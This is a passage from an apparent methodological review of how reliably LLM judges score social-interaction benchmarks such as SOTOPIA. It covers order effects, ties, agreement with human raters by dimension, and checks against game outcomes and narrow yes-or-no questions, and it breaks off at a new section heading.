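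Ties also cause most of the failures to form a consistent ranking. A judge may call $83 and $85 a tie, and $85 and $87 a tie, but prefer $83 to $87. This breaks the rules of a strict ranking, but it is reasonable for a judge that treats small differences as ties. The usual remedy for order effects makes such cases more common, because it records a tie whenever swapping the order changes the winner.

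The proposed remedy keeps the probabilities that a single verdict throws away. For scores, it takes the probability-weighted mean on a 100-point scale and converts it to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probabilities from both orders:

support for A = P(A wins | A first) + P(A wins | B first)

The new method adds the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict (A, B or a tie) across both orders of the transcripts, then picks the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the probabilities for A, B and a tie are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when A comes first, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 when B does. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts contradict each other. The new method picks A because the totals are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and swapping the transcripts can't change that result.

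The table shows results on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A group of five answers counts as inconsistent if it contains at least one circle or contradictory set of ties.

| Judge | Score conflicts, before and after | Inconsistent groups of five, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7%, 29.2% | 54.7%, 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7%, 23.8% | 37.0%, 8.5% |
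| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3%, 14.9% | 15.2%, 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0%, 22.6% | 24.3%, 6.0% |

Rankings became much more consistent, but conflicts between scores and comparisons fell only modestly. These results fit the explanation for ties better than the one for scores, because a 100-point scale should have removed more of the score conflicts if coarse scales were their main cause.

The comparisons also became 1 to 7 points more accurate. Ties counted as wrong in this test, so breaking them would raise accuracy even if the judge picked at random. The method makes verdicts more consistent, but a judge that picks the wrong transcript in both orders will still pick it after the probabilities are added.

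### Rewording the instructions

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different winners. Yagubyan tested two prompts on ten questions with two judges, using 20 runs for each wording. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge". The other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, two with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4.1-mini.

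Some of those changes may be noise. If a judge is evenly split on a pair, the majority of 20 runs can easily change even when the prompt stays the same, and Yagubyan didn't run a second set with the same prompt as a control. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a better design, in which five judges evaluate every item at temperature 0 under six conditions that combine both orders with three versions of the instructions. The zero temperature removes most of the sampling noise, and the combinations separate the effect of order from that of wording. However, one version tells the judge to reject an answer for any material error, so some verdicts would change because of that new rule.

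SAGE's instability and violation scores for Qwen3-4B barely changed under different prompts. This is compatible with Yagubyan's result, because a new prompt can change which pairs a judge gets wrong while leaving the number of contradictions about the same.

### From single answers to conversations

There is less evidence on conversations. SAGE, TrustJudge and the counts of circles all used answers to questions. TrustJudge's test also included role-play requests, but these asked for a reply in character rather than a conversation between two agents. On those requests, Llama 3.1 8B's score conflicts fell from 35% to 27% and Qwen2.5 7B's stayed at 28%.

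*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) contains the best test on whole conversations. It used recordings of strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered questions about how the conversation went. Pairing each of 91 very successful conversations with each of 35 unsuccessful ones gave 3,185 pairs, which the judges compared in both orders. The table shows how often each judge, using its best prompt, identified the more successful conversation from the transcripts.

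| Judge | From separate scores | In direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.3% | 91.0% |

When comparing two conversations directly, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 picked the first about 90% of the time. Each conversation came first equally often, so they couldn't be right more than about 60% of the time. Qwen2.5's accuracy also differed by 39 percentage points between direct comparison and scoring each conversation separately, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 39% of comparisons. Qwen3.5-27B was about equally accurate with both methods, which suggests that direct comparison of long conversations can work, but it was no better than separate scoring.

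Order effects can also be small. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken replies in multi-turn dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first position by 4.7%, while humans leaned slightly towards the second.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts on conversations. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) had a judge decide whether customer-service agents had resolved callers' problems. The original instruction allowed a transfer to a human only if "absolutely necessary", and the judge's verdicts varied between runs when a caller's SIM card was locked. Adding that a locked SIM card requires a transfer made the verdicts consistent in two of these cases, but they still varied in three. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which studies agents in 24 social games, reports that its main conclusions held when the judge and prompt were changed. Those conclusions concern patterns across many games, which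 can hold even if many individual verdicts change.

None of these studies used SOTOPIA episodes, and the usual SOTOPIA scoring rules out some of the contradictions. Numerical scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and a judge that reads one episode at a time can't favour the first of two. Its criteria can still shift between episodes, however. It may score one episode on the price and the next on manners, and the scores will look consistent because the judge never compares the two.

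Even then, an order effect could remain. The judge scores both agents in the same response, so its scores for the first may influence its scores for the second. A researcher could check this by reversing the order of the agents and having the judge score the episode again.

Contradictions between scores and comparisons may well be more common with SOTOPIA's rubric than with an overall verdict. When Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, the average conflict rate was 52%, compared with 23% for overall quality, though the two figures come from different sets of questions. SOTOPIA's rubric has seven separate dimensions and barely describes the middle of each scale. Its episodes are much shorter than 25-minute conversations, which should make them easier to compare. But researchers often use them to compare versions of the same model, and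 those comparisons are closer to SAGE's hard set than to its easy one.

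## Agreement with human raters, dimension by dimension

A model that judges consistently can still score conversations differently from people, so measuring its agreement with them requires human ratings of the same conversations. For the SOTOPIA rubric, most of the evidence comes from the ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected in 2023 to test gpt-4-0613.

### The 2023 ratings

Models played both characters in 180 of the 222 rated episodes, and the other 42 had at least one human player. Two raters scored both characters in each episode on all seven dimensions and wrote a reason for each score. They didn't know which characters were played by humans.

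Zhou and colleagues turned away workers whose trial ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own, so the raters weren't a cross-section of the public. The researchers also read the raters' reasons for their scores in the quarter of each batch with the least agreement, and had episodes rated again if those reasons didn't follow the guidelines. The human scores therefore represent the researchers' reading of the rubric, as applied by careful people.

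The researchers compared GPT-4's score with the average of the two human ratings. In the table, "same order" roughly estimates the chance that GPT-4 and the humans rank two randomly chosen model-played characters the same way, where guessing gives 50%. It is calculated from the correlation r as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This formula assumes bell-shaped scores, so it doesn't work for social rules and secrets, where most scores are 0.

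| Dimension | Correlation, model-played | Correlation, human-played | Same order | Kappa between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 71% | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 69% | 0.16 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 65% | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 61% | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | – | 0.75 |
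| Secrets | 0.22 | undefined | – | 0.95 |

On goal completion, the judge agrees with the humans on about three pairs in four. That is good enough to compare two agents over hundreds of episodes, as long as the judge's mistakes don't favour one of them, but too unreliable to determine how well one particular buyer did. The judge's scores for finances and relationship can be used the same way, but with more caution. For believability and knowledge, its agreement with the humans is closer to chance than to perfect agreement, so a small difference between two agents' averages means little unless human ratings confirm it.

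Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can replace human raters on some dimensions when models play the characters, but only on goal completion when humans play them. They write that the correlation with human ratings drops for human players on every dimension except goal completion, but it also rises for social rules.

Most of these changes could be due to chance. The 42 episodes contain only about 50 human-played characters, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.16 to 0.63. Only the fall for finances, from 0.62 to 0.34, is clearly too large to be chance. Even that fall may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to who played them, because humans played only the 20 hardest tasks, while the models played the whole range.

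### Why people agreed most where the judge did worst

Secrets have the highest kappa between human raters and the lowest correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings, largely because hardly anyone leaked anything. The two numbers are therefore weak evidence that people spot leaks more easily than GPT-4 does.

The researchers grouped the 11-point scale into five bins, so chance agreement in their free-marginal kappa is 20%. A kappa of 0.95 means that the raters chose the same bin for 96% of characters, since (0.96 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.95. If nearly every character deserves a 0, two raters can agree on 96% of characters while disagreeing about many of the leaks.

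Suppose two humans and the judge each rate the same 100 characters and report four leaks in total, all equally serious. The two humans agree on two leaks, while the judge and a human agree on only one.

| | Both report a leak | Only one does | Neither does | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 2 | 4 | 94 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Judge and human | 1 | 6 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

These invented counts reproduce both published figures. The judge's kappa is almost as high as a second human's, although the judge misses three of the four leaks that the human found. Even the humans look mediocre when agreement is measured by correlation. The real counts may differ, but a kappa of 0.95 doesn't show that people detect leaks reliably.

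The same effect raises the paper's overall kappa of 0.503, which Zhou and colleagues call moderate agreement. That figure is the unweighted mean of the seven dimensions' kappas. The kappas for secrets, social rules and finances, where 0 is often the obvious answer, average 0.80, while those for the other four dimensions average 0.28.

GPT-4 gave every human-played character a 0 on secrets, so its correlation with the human raters is undefined for those characters. The human raters gave people who played with other people an average of -0.50, which means they marked leaks in some conversations that GPT-4 scored 0. A 0 from GPT-4 is therefore very weak evidence that an agent kept its secret.

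### Generous scores and narrow gaps

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human score. When the two scores differed, GPT-4's was more often higher. The next table lists GPT-4's average first and the human average second.

| Dimension | GPT-4 as agent | GPT-3.5 as agent | Llama-2 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 9.28, 7.63 | 9.15, 6.80 | 8.10, 4.28 |
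| Goal completion | 7.62, 7.30 | 6.45, 5.19 | 5.38, 4.27 |
| Knowledge | 3.73, 3.11 | 3.40, 2.45 | 3.11, 1.78 |
| Relationship | 1.94, 1.86 | 1.23, 1.32 | 0.91, 0.96 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.12 |
| Secrets | -0.14, -0.27 | -0.08, -0.18 | -0.14, -0.37 |
| Social rules | -0.07, -0.36 | -0.08, -0.59 | -0.11, -0.67 |
| Overall | 3.31, 2.81 | 2.93, 2.18 | 2.52, 1.48 |

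The two averages come from different sets of episodes. The judge scored every pairing of models on all 450 tasks, while the humans rated a sample that left out MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model. This difference probably doesn't explain the judge's higher scores. Zhou and colleagues found that a weak partner makes the other agent perform worse, so including MPT-30b-chat should have lowered the judge's averages.

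The judge's scores exceeded the human scores most for the worst agent. On believability, it scored GPT-4 1.65 points higher than the humans did, and Llama-2 3.82 points higher. The gap between the two models was 3.35 points in the human scores but only 1.18 in the judge's. Because the size of this bias differs between agents, it doesn't cancel out when they are compared. The judge still ranks the three models in the same order as the humans on every dimension except secrets, where it ties GPT-4 and Llama-2. But models this far apart are easy to rank, and a judge that shrinks gaps to about a third of their size may well miss a small one.

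The judge's generosity also depends on the conversations. On the hardest tasks, when GPT-4 played with humans, the judge gave it 4.85 for goal completion, while the human raters gave it 5.25. In the judge's scores, humans did significantly better than GPT-4 on those tasks whether their partner was GPT-4 or another human, but in the human raters' scores, they did so only when their partner was GPT-4.

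Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's scores fell between the two human ratings. They grouped characters with similar human ranges and averaged GPT-4's scores for each group. The averages were often well above the human range for secrets and social rules, but usually inside it or close to it for the other five dimensions. Failing this test is a bad sign because the test is lenient. If one rater gives a 3 and the other an 8, any score from 3 to 8 passes.

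The judge may be lenient on social rules partly because it had less guidance than the human raters. Both had the same basic instructions, but the humans also saw worked examples. In one, a man keeps haggling after the other person has made a generous offer, and the guidelines treat this impoliteness as a minor violation that deserves a slightly negative score. The judge's prompt contains no examples and asks only about moral rules or laws. The same may be true of finances, where the humans were told that a free pizza is worth one point.

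Newer judges can instead exaggerate the gaps between models. In *EmplifAI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and crowd workers scored Japanese medical dialogues on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The judge's averages for OpenAI's o3-pro were between 4.97 and 5 on every quality, while the humans' were between 3.87 and 4.57. But the judge scored a small Japanese model lower than the humans did, with an average of 2.91 compared with their 3.39. The gap between the two models was therefore 2.1 points in the judge's scores and only 0.8 in the humans'. Among o3-pro's dialogues, the judge's scores barely varied and didn't correlate significantly with the human scores.

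Scores on the SOTOPIA rubric have also moved closer together as agents have improved. In the 2026 ratings by Kang and colleagues, with Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, GPT-4o averages 9.12 for goal completion and GPT-6 Astra averages 9.75, so both are in the top tenth of the scale. The agents may be that good at these tasks, but a judge that is generous to weak agents would produce the same pattern.

### More detailed instructions and a different judge

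The rubric barely describes middle scores, so Zhou and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 a description of each part of each scale. For relationship, for example, -5 to -3 meant a significant decline with growing conflict or detachment. With these descriptions, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.57 for finances, from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability, and from 0.22 to 0.03 for secrets. It rose by 0.01 for relationship and didn't change for goal completion or knowledge.

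For social rules, the correlation went from 0.33 to -0.59. Taken literally, this means the judge now tended to give better scores to the characters humans rated worse. Two sets of scores that are both nearly always 0 can't produce a correlation this low. In the example with 100 characters and four leaks, the lowest possible correlation is -0.04. Either the new wording made the judge see violations in a large share of the conversations that humans considered clean, or the number is a misprint. The descriptions didn't help in either case. They may have described the wrong thing, since worked examples like the pizza tie a score to an event, while "significant decline" leaves the judge to decide what is significant.

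The choice of judge mattered far more. With Llama-2 as the judge, the correlation was 0.24 for goal completion, 0.13 for finances, 0.11 for relationship and 0.05 for knowledge. Only believability, at 0.35, came near GPT-4's result. Secrets and social rules had no correlation, presumably because Llama-2 gave everyone the same score. Validating the rubric with GPT-4 would therefore not have justified using it with Llama-2, whose scores were close to noise.

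### Does human disagreement set a ceiling?

If two careful human raters agree with each other on goal completion with a kappa of only 0.38, a defender of the judge might object that it seems unfair to expect more from a model.

A judge's correlation with the average of two raters' scores has a ceiling, but it is higher than the agreement between the raters because the average is steadier than either rater alone. If the average has reliability R, a judge that tracked the underlying quality perfectly would have a correlation of √R with that average. Two raters who correlate at 0.5 have an average with a reliability of 0.67, by the Spearman-Brown formula, so the ceiling is 0.82. For GPT-4 to reach 0.71 on goal completion, the human average must have had a reliability of at least 0.71², or 0.50. The kappa of 0.38 did not limit GPT-4's correlation to 0.38, partly because kappa counts ratings one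 bin apart as a complete disagreement.

The same arithmetic weakens the common claim that a model agrees with human raters better than they agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, found this result for its judge. It attributes the result to the judge being compared with an average of three ratings, while each annotator was compared with a single rating. A fairer comparison would measure how well one more human matched the same average.

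The data come from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotionally and ethically difficult conversations. A simulated user with a fixed personality became increasingly heated over several turns, and GPT-4o judged how well the chatbot handled the conversation. Three annotators who had no part in the research rated 70 of the dialogues blind, using the same prompts and rubric as GPT-4o. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the second using the formulas for averaged ratings.

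| Quality | Reliability of the three-person average | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Expected from one more human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o did about as well as another annotator on empathy and tone, and clearly worse on the other two dimensions. With 70 dialogues, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or more, and this margin is only approximate for GPT-4o's correlations, which are rank correlations. Human disagreement can't explain the pattern, though. The annotators were slightly more consistent on ethical guidance than on tone, where GPT-4o did much better, even though Deng and colleagues suggest that people agree less about ethical judgments.

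Raters who often disagree with each other can also produce a usable majority answer. For *Agent Sociodrama* (2026), thirteen raters read short excerpts and decided whether the relationship between the speakers had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.288, but a majority of at least seven gave the same answer on 21 items. The judge matched the majority on 16 of those items, or 76%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 89%.

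The judge marked about 76% of relationship changes as improvements, while the human raters marked only about 40% that way. Two sets of labels with such different shares of improvements can match on at most 64% of items, yet the reported agreement is 76%. The two comparisons presumably cover different labels, and the agreement figure excludes every item on which the raters were split. A judge that reads friendliness into neutral exchanges would also inflate SOTOPIA's relationship scores.

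Low agreement among human raters may also come more from the rating scale than from the conversations. In the human evaluation for *AURA*, raters mostly agreed on which of two systems was better, but their scores from 1 to 5 had an alpha of only 0.43. Raters may agree that a buyer who paid $83 did better than one who paid $86, but still disagree on whether the better result deserves a 6 or an 8.

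### A validation that later judges inherited

Later papers often rely on the 2023 study behind the SOTOPIA rubric to justify using judges it didn't test. That study validated gpt-4-0613, mainly on goal completion. In their work on adaptive social learning, Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o as a proxy for human judgment because "studies have validated its high correlation with human evaluations". They also report results from Claude and Llama judges, and acknowledge in an appendix that nobody has validated those judges against humans on SOTOPIA.

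Three annotators also preferred the new method to its rivals on goal completion, relationship and finances, so the ranking doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone. But the 2023 judge already agreed best with human raters on those three dimensions. No human ratings here support the results on the other four, which make up four-sevenths of the overall score.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, use the same seven dimensions to reward individual remarks during training. They note that different families of models agree well about which remarks helped, with rank correlations above 0.7. However, models can share a mistake. In their study of agents that use fewer words, Gong and colleagues kept the 2023 wording for dimensions such as knowledge and believability. They tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 as judges and found that some judges gave higher scores than others. They state that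 they haven't established agreement with humans.

Repeating the 2023 check would be cheap, because a new judge could score the same 222 episodes and be compared with the existing human ratings. But those episodes come from 2023 models, which often made crude mistakes, such as losing track of their own identity. Having two people rate each of 222 newer episodes, at the 2023 pay and pace, would cost about $900 to $1,400 in wages, less than the $2,400 of AI that the median OpenAI researcher now uses in a day.

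### What newer judges have been tested on

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a new validation of the rubric. It simulates a small town of 25 characters whose moods carry over from one conversation to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the results on six qualities, two of which, believability and social rules, come from SOTOPIA. Linguists also rated a sample. Krippendorff's alpha between humans and judge was 0.825 for all qualities together and 0.732 for believability.

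The figure for believability is more informative than the pooled alpha, which counts differences between qualities as agreement. If everyone scores believability around 8 and empathy around 5, the pooled alpha rises even if nobody agrees on which character was more believable. A believability figure of 0.732 is encouraging because GPT-4's earlier correlation on this dimension was 0.45, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. As before, the judge's scores for communication clustered near the top of the scale, and violations of social rules were too rare for agreement on them to be meaningful.

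Studies with other rubrics give a mixed picture:

- In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for 200 role-play replies correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other. This compares the judge with individual humans, so averaging doesn't flatter it.
- In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025), judges read complete conversations between people and models and predicted whether the human rating was low, medium or high. GPT-5.2 was right 34% to 58% of the time, depending on the quality, and GPT-4o 35% to 58%. Their averages were 51% and 42%, so the newer model was better but still wrong about half the time.
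- Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three clinical experts rate replies to 1,000 messages from people seeking support, without knowing who or what had written them. All this was single replies, not conversations. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were systematically too generous. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy and partly unreliable on safety and relevance.

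GPT-4o agreed with human raters most on empathy in the study by Deng and colleagues, but empathy was one of the judges' weaker dimensions in the study by Badawi and colleagues. A quality with the same name can be easy to judge in one setting and hard in another, so a correlation from one study may not hold in the next. The two studies also measured different things. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before comparing judges with experts, so their figures describe how well a judge compares models, not how well it scores individual replies.

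A judge can be more reliable at ranking systems than at scoring single conversations. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) had Gemma 4 rate conversations in which a simulated user asks a coding agent to fix a program, and compared its scores with human ratings of 360 dialogues, 30 for each of twelve systems. On a three-point scale, weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Among pairs of systems that the humans had clearly told apart, the judge ranked all 42 correctly for naturalness and 43 of 51 for coherence. Averaging over 30 dialogues had removed much of the error. But the judge still got eight of the coherence pairs wrong, and since these were the easy pairs, it may do worse on systems that are closer in quality.

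Agreement can also be high because raters nearly always prefer the same model. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the majority of three annotators, who spent about an hour on each long role-play. In one comparison, the humans preferred one model in 95% of samples and the judge preferred it in all of them, so they agreed 95% of the time. A judge that always chose that model without reading the role-plays would have had the same agreement rate.

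Current judges find almost no violations of social rules. In the ratings by Kang and colleagues, agents as different as Qwen3-8B and GPT-6 Astra average 0.00. *SocialGym* (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B score 4,588 episodes of social games on the SOTOPIA rubric, and the social rules score was 0 almost everywhere, because deceiving an opponent is part of the game and doesn't count as a violation. In ordinary scenarios, zeros could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the judge is as lenient as GPT-4 was in 2023.

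## Narrower questions and outcomes that can be checked

A judge's scores are easier to check when the question is narrower. For example, the judge can be asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether agent 1 revealed a particular fact to agent 3, instead of rating an agent's secret keeping from -10 to 0. Another approach is to study conversations with a result that a program can determine, such as who won a game. Both approaches assume that judges are reliable when the question is concrete. The evidence mostly supports this, though less strongly than one would think from the published percentages.

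### One conversation, scored both ways

Suppose the man selling the antique chair brings his sister into the conversation. He doesn't want the buyer to know that he would accept $82 or that he has to move out by Friday, but his sister may know both. He tells the buyer that he has a lowest price but won't name it, then privately messages his sister that he would take $82. When the buyer asks why he is selling, he answers that the new tenants arrive on Saturday.

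A judge that rates this from -10 to 0 has to decide whether the remark about the tenants is a leak, whether admitting to a lowest price is also a leak, whether the private message matters, and how many points to take off for each. Scores of 0, -3 and -7 could all be defensible, and the score alone wouldn't show which decisions led to it.

The narrow version asks about each fact separately:

| Did the seller reveal to the buyer that he... | Answer | Reason |
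|---|---|---|
| would accept $82? | No | He gave the amount only in the private message |
| has to move out by Friday? | Yes | New tenants on Saturday amount to the same thing |

Anyone who doubts an answer can check one sentence instead of arguing about the whole conversation. The researcher also knows in advance that the seller had two facts to protect, so they can count the leaks a lenient judge misses. But the second answer still takes some judgment, because another reader might call the remark only a hint. The two answers also count equally, even if only one leak would cost the seller money.

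### Item by item

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built entirely from such questions. It extends SOTOPIA to groups of three to five agents who can speak to everyone or send private messages. The 160 scenarios take place at work, and each agent starts with a list of facts and instructions on which to share and which to withhold. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave.

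The judge, GPT-5.2, sees these lists, a hidden list of the facts each agent should find out, and the full transcript. It makes four kinds of decision:

- Disclosure: did the agent pass on the facts it should share, through the right channel, and withhold the others?
- Inquiry: did it ask the right colleague for each fact it needed?
- Timing: in which round did it first learn each of those facts?
- Privacy violations: which protected facts reached someone who shouldn't have them?

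A program then turns the decisions into scores. The privacy violation rate, for example, is the number of leaks divided by the number of private facts, capped at 1.

The instructions settle many cases that the original rubric leaves open. Mentioning an early termination clause is not a leak, but stating that the penalty is 35% of the remaining fees is. A paraphrase or an approximate figure counts as a leak, and leaking the same fact twice counts as two leaks. Separate decisions also show how agents fail. In 79.8% of failed inquiries, the agent never asked. It asked the wrong person in 10.3% and used the wrong channel in 9.9%.

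Two co-authors checked the judge by marking each of its decisions on 30 transcripts as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 360 transcripts as a second judge.

| Decision | Judge correct | Agreement between the two people | Correlation between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.98 |
| Inquiry | 92.9% | 94.0% | 0.79 |
| Timing | 92.7% | 93.8% | 0.90 |
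| Privacy violations | 82.1% | 96.4% | 0.74 |
| All decisions | 94.7% | 95.8% | – |

Privacy violations have the lowest accuracy of the four kinds of decision, although they come closest to the ideal yes-or-no question. The overall 94.7% mostly reflects the other three kinds, since it is higher than the plain average of the four figures, 91.7%. YS and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on privacy to false alarms in which the judge treated naming a topic as revealing a fact, even though its instructions rule this out and give an example. They consider this the safer kind of error for a privacy measure, but it may be unfair to a discreet agent, which usually has to name a subject to openly decline to discuss it.

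The privacy figures also seem to rest on very few decisions. They match 23 and 27 out of 28, and if the sample was that small, the 95% interval for the judge's accuracy runs from 64% to 92%. The number may be small because the privacy prompt asks the judge to list the violations it finds. If the annotators checked only that list, they could find false alarms but not leaks the judge had missed. The disclosure decisions do cover withheld facts, but agents probably kept most of those to themselves, which makes the decisions easy to get right.

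The second judge ranked the 12 combinations of model and prompting method much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.92. YS and colleagues call the two rankings identical, which would require a correlation of 1. Their larger findings probably don't depend on which judge was used. With one prompting method, for example, GPT-4o's violation rate fell from 9.2% to 1.9%.

### Checking an answer is easier than giving one

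The annotators who produced the 94.7% figure saw the judge's decision before making their own. This is easier than rating blind, but it leaves annotators open to suggestion. An annotator who reads that there was no leak may skim the transcript instead of searching it for one. Annotators are also likely to accept the judge's decision in doubtful cases. Suppose an annotator working blind would agree with the judge on 85% of decisions. If seeing the judge's answer persuades the annotator to agree in a third of the remaining cases, the measured accuracy rises to 90% without any improvement in the judge.

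Narrow questions limit this problem only when the judge reports that something happened. An annotator can check a report that an agent revealed a figure by reading the sentence in which it did, but has to read the whole conversation to check a report that the agent never revealed it. A better test would be to have people answer the same questions without seeing the judge's answers. It would take less work to reverse some of the judge's decisions at random and count how many reversals the annotators catch.

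The same problem may affect *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants that serve several people at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged each response against a few pass-or-fail criteria, and 11 people recruited online then gave 869 labels. They agreed with the judge on 82.6% of labels (kappa 0.63) and with each other on 79.3% (kappa 0.56). But they "saw the judge's textual evidence" while they worked, which may mean that they read the judge's reasons, and these could have pulled their labels towards the judge's, or only that they worked from the same text as the judge.

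Either way, people don't seem to have simply followed the judge. If each person had disagreed with it on a random 17.4% of labels, two people would have agreed with each other 71% of the time. They actually agreed 79.3% of the time, which implies that both rejected the judge's answer on about 7% of decisions, compared with 3% by chance. This estimate is rough because the two agreement figures cover slightly different sets of labels, but it suggests that the judge made errors that people could recognize independently.

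Splitting a rating into items also leaves open how much each item should count. In one case, a mother tells the home assistant not to let the father know what his birthday present is or what it cost. When he asks, Gemma 4 12B tells him that it is an espresso machine for $389.99. The response fails the criterion about revealing the present, but it passes the criteria about not pretending to know nothing and not taking unnecessary action, so a complete leak earns two points out of three. Xiong and colleagues also report how often a response passes every criterion, and the two rates can differ widely. On the English cases, Phi-4-Multimodal passed 32.0% of the individual criteria but passed every criterion in only 5.4% of the cases.

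### When the rules decide who won

Games can be used to check a judge without relying on anyone's opinion, because the rules determine every result. *SocialGym* has 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves. Qwen3.8-27B used the SOTOPIA rubric to score 4,588 episodes played by ten models.

In the 18 competitive games, 15,501 pairs of players finished the same episode with different results. The judge gave the more successful player the higher overall score in 92.5% of these pairs, with ties counting as half. Without the goal scores, agreement fell to 81.0%. Ranking the ten models by the judge's average scores also gave almost the same order as ranking them by game results, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 without goal scores.

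This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge can tell from the transcript who won. For goal completion, it only has to read the result and give the winner more points. Leaving out the goal scores doesn't solve this, since a judge that knows who won may also rate the winner as more believable or better informed. The winner may also have deserved those ratings, and we can't tell from the 81.0% which explanation is right.

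The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because a single game between two werewolves and four villagers produces eight pairs from one result. The models are easy to rank too, since they range from a very small Qwen model to GPT-5-mini.

The study shows that the judge can follow a game with several players and hidden roles, match the results to the right players, and give scores that rarely contradict those results. A harder test would be to remove the result from the transcript, or cut the transcript off before the final vote, and check whether the players with higher scores still tended to win.

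The games also offer some indirect evidence on secrets, where GPT-4's scores correlated least with human ratings in 2023. In Chameleon, all but one of the players know a secret word and have to show each other that they know it without revealing it to the one who doesn't. In Spyfall, everyone but the spy knows a location. A program can search the transcripts for the word or the location. The models that kept these secrets best also tended to do well on FANToM, a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation, with correlations of 0.85 for Chameleon and 0.91 for Spyfall. The judge's secrets scores correlated at 0.67 with FANToM but only 0.10 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

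So the judge may detect real differences in secret keeping when leaks are common, as they are in these games. But with only ten models, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The word search also makes mistakes. The researchers read 40 of the Chameleon episodes it had flagged, and in four of them players had named the word only as one possibility.

### Finished tasks and good conversations

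*TOOLTURNS* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses the same judge to answer a narrow and a broad question about the same dialogues. Nine models acted as assistants with access to online tools. In each of 2,620 problems, a simulated user made a vague request, such as asking when the next big game was, and followed it with two more. The judge gave a yes or no answer on whether the assistant had fully met each request. It also scored the dialogue on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

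Agreement with human labels was higher for task success (kappa 0.68) than for dialogue quality (weighted kappa 0.53). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A plain kappa for quality would probably be lower.

The two kinds of score also rank the assistants very differently, with a correlation of only 0.23, so the quality score is a poor guide to which assistant will meet the most requests. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score, 0.817 out of 1, but met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share of the nine assistants. GLM-5.2 met 67.9%, the second-highest share, but ranked seventh on quality. GPT-5.4-mini used the fewest tool calls and stayed consistent with what the tools returned, so its dialogues looked efficient and coherent whether or not the user got an answer. In one dialogue it scored 0.925 for quality but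 met none of the three requests.

When the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on a request, it gets only the tool results from that part of the dialogue, so it may reject an answer that correctly reuses something the assistant found earlier. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured how much this affects the success rates or the ranking.

### Two judges, one rubric

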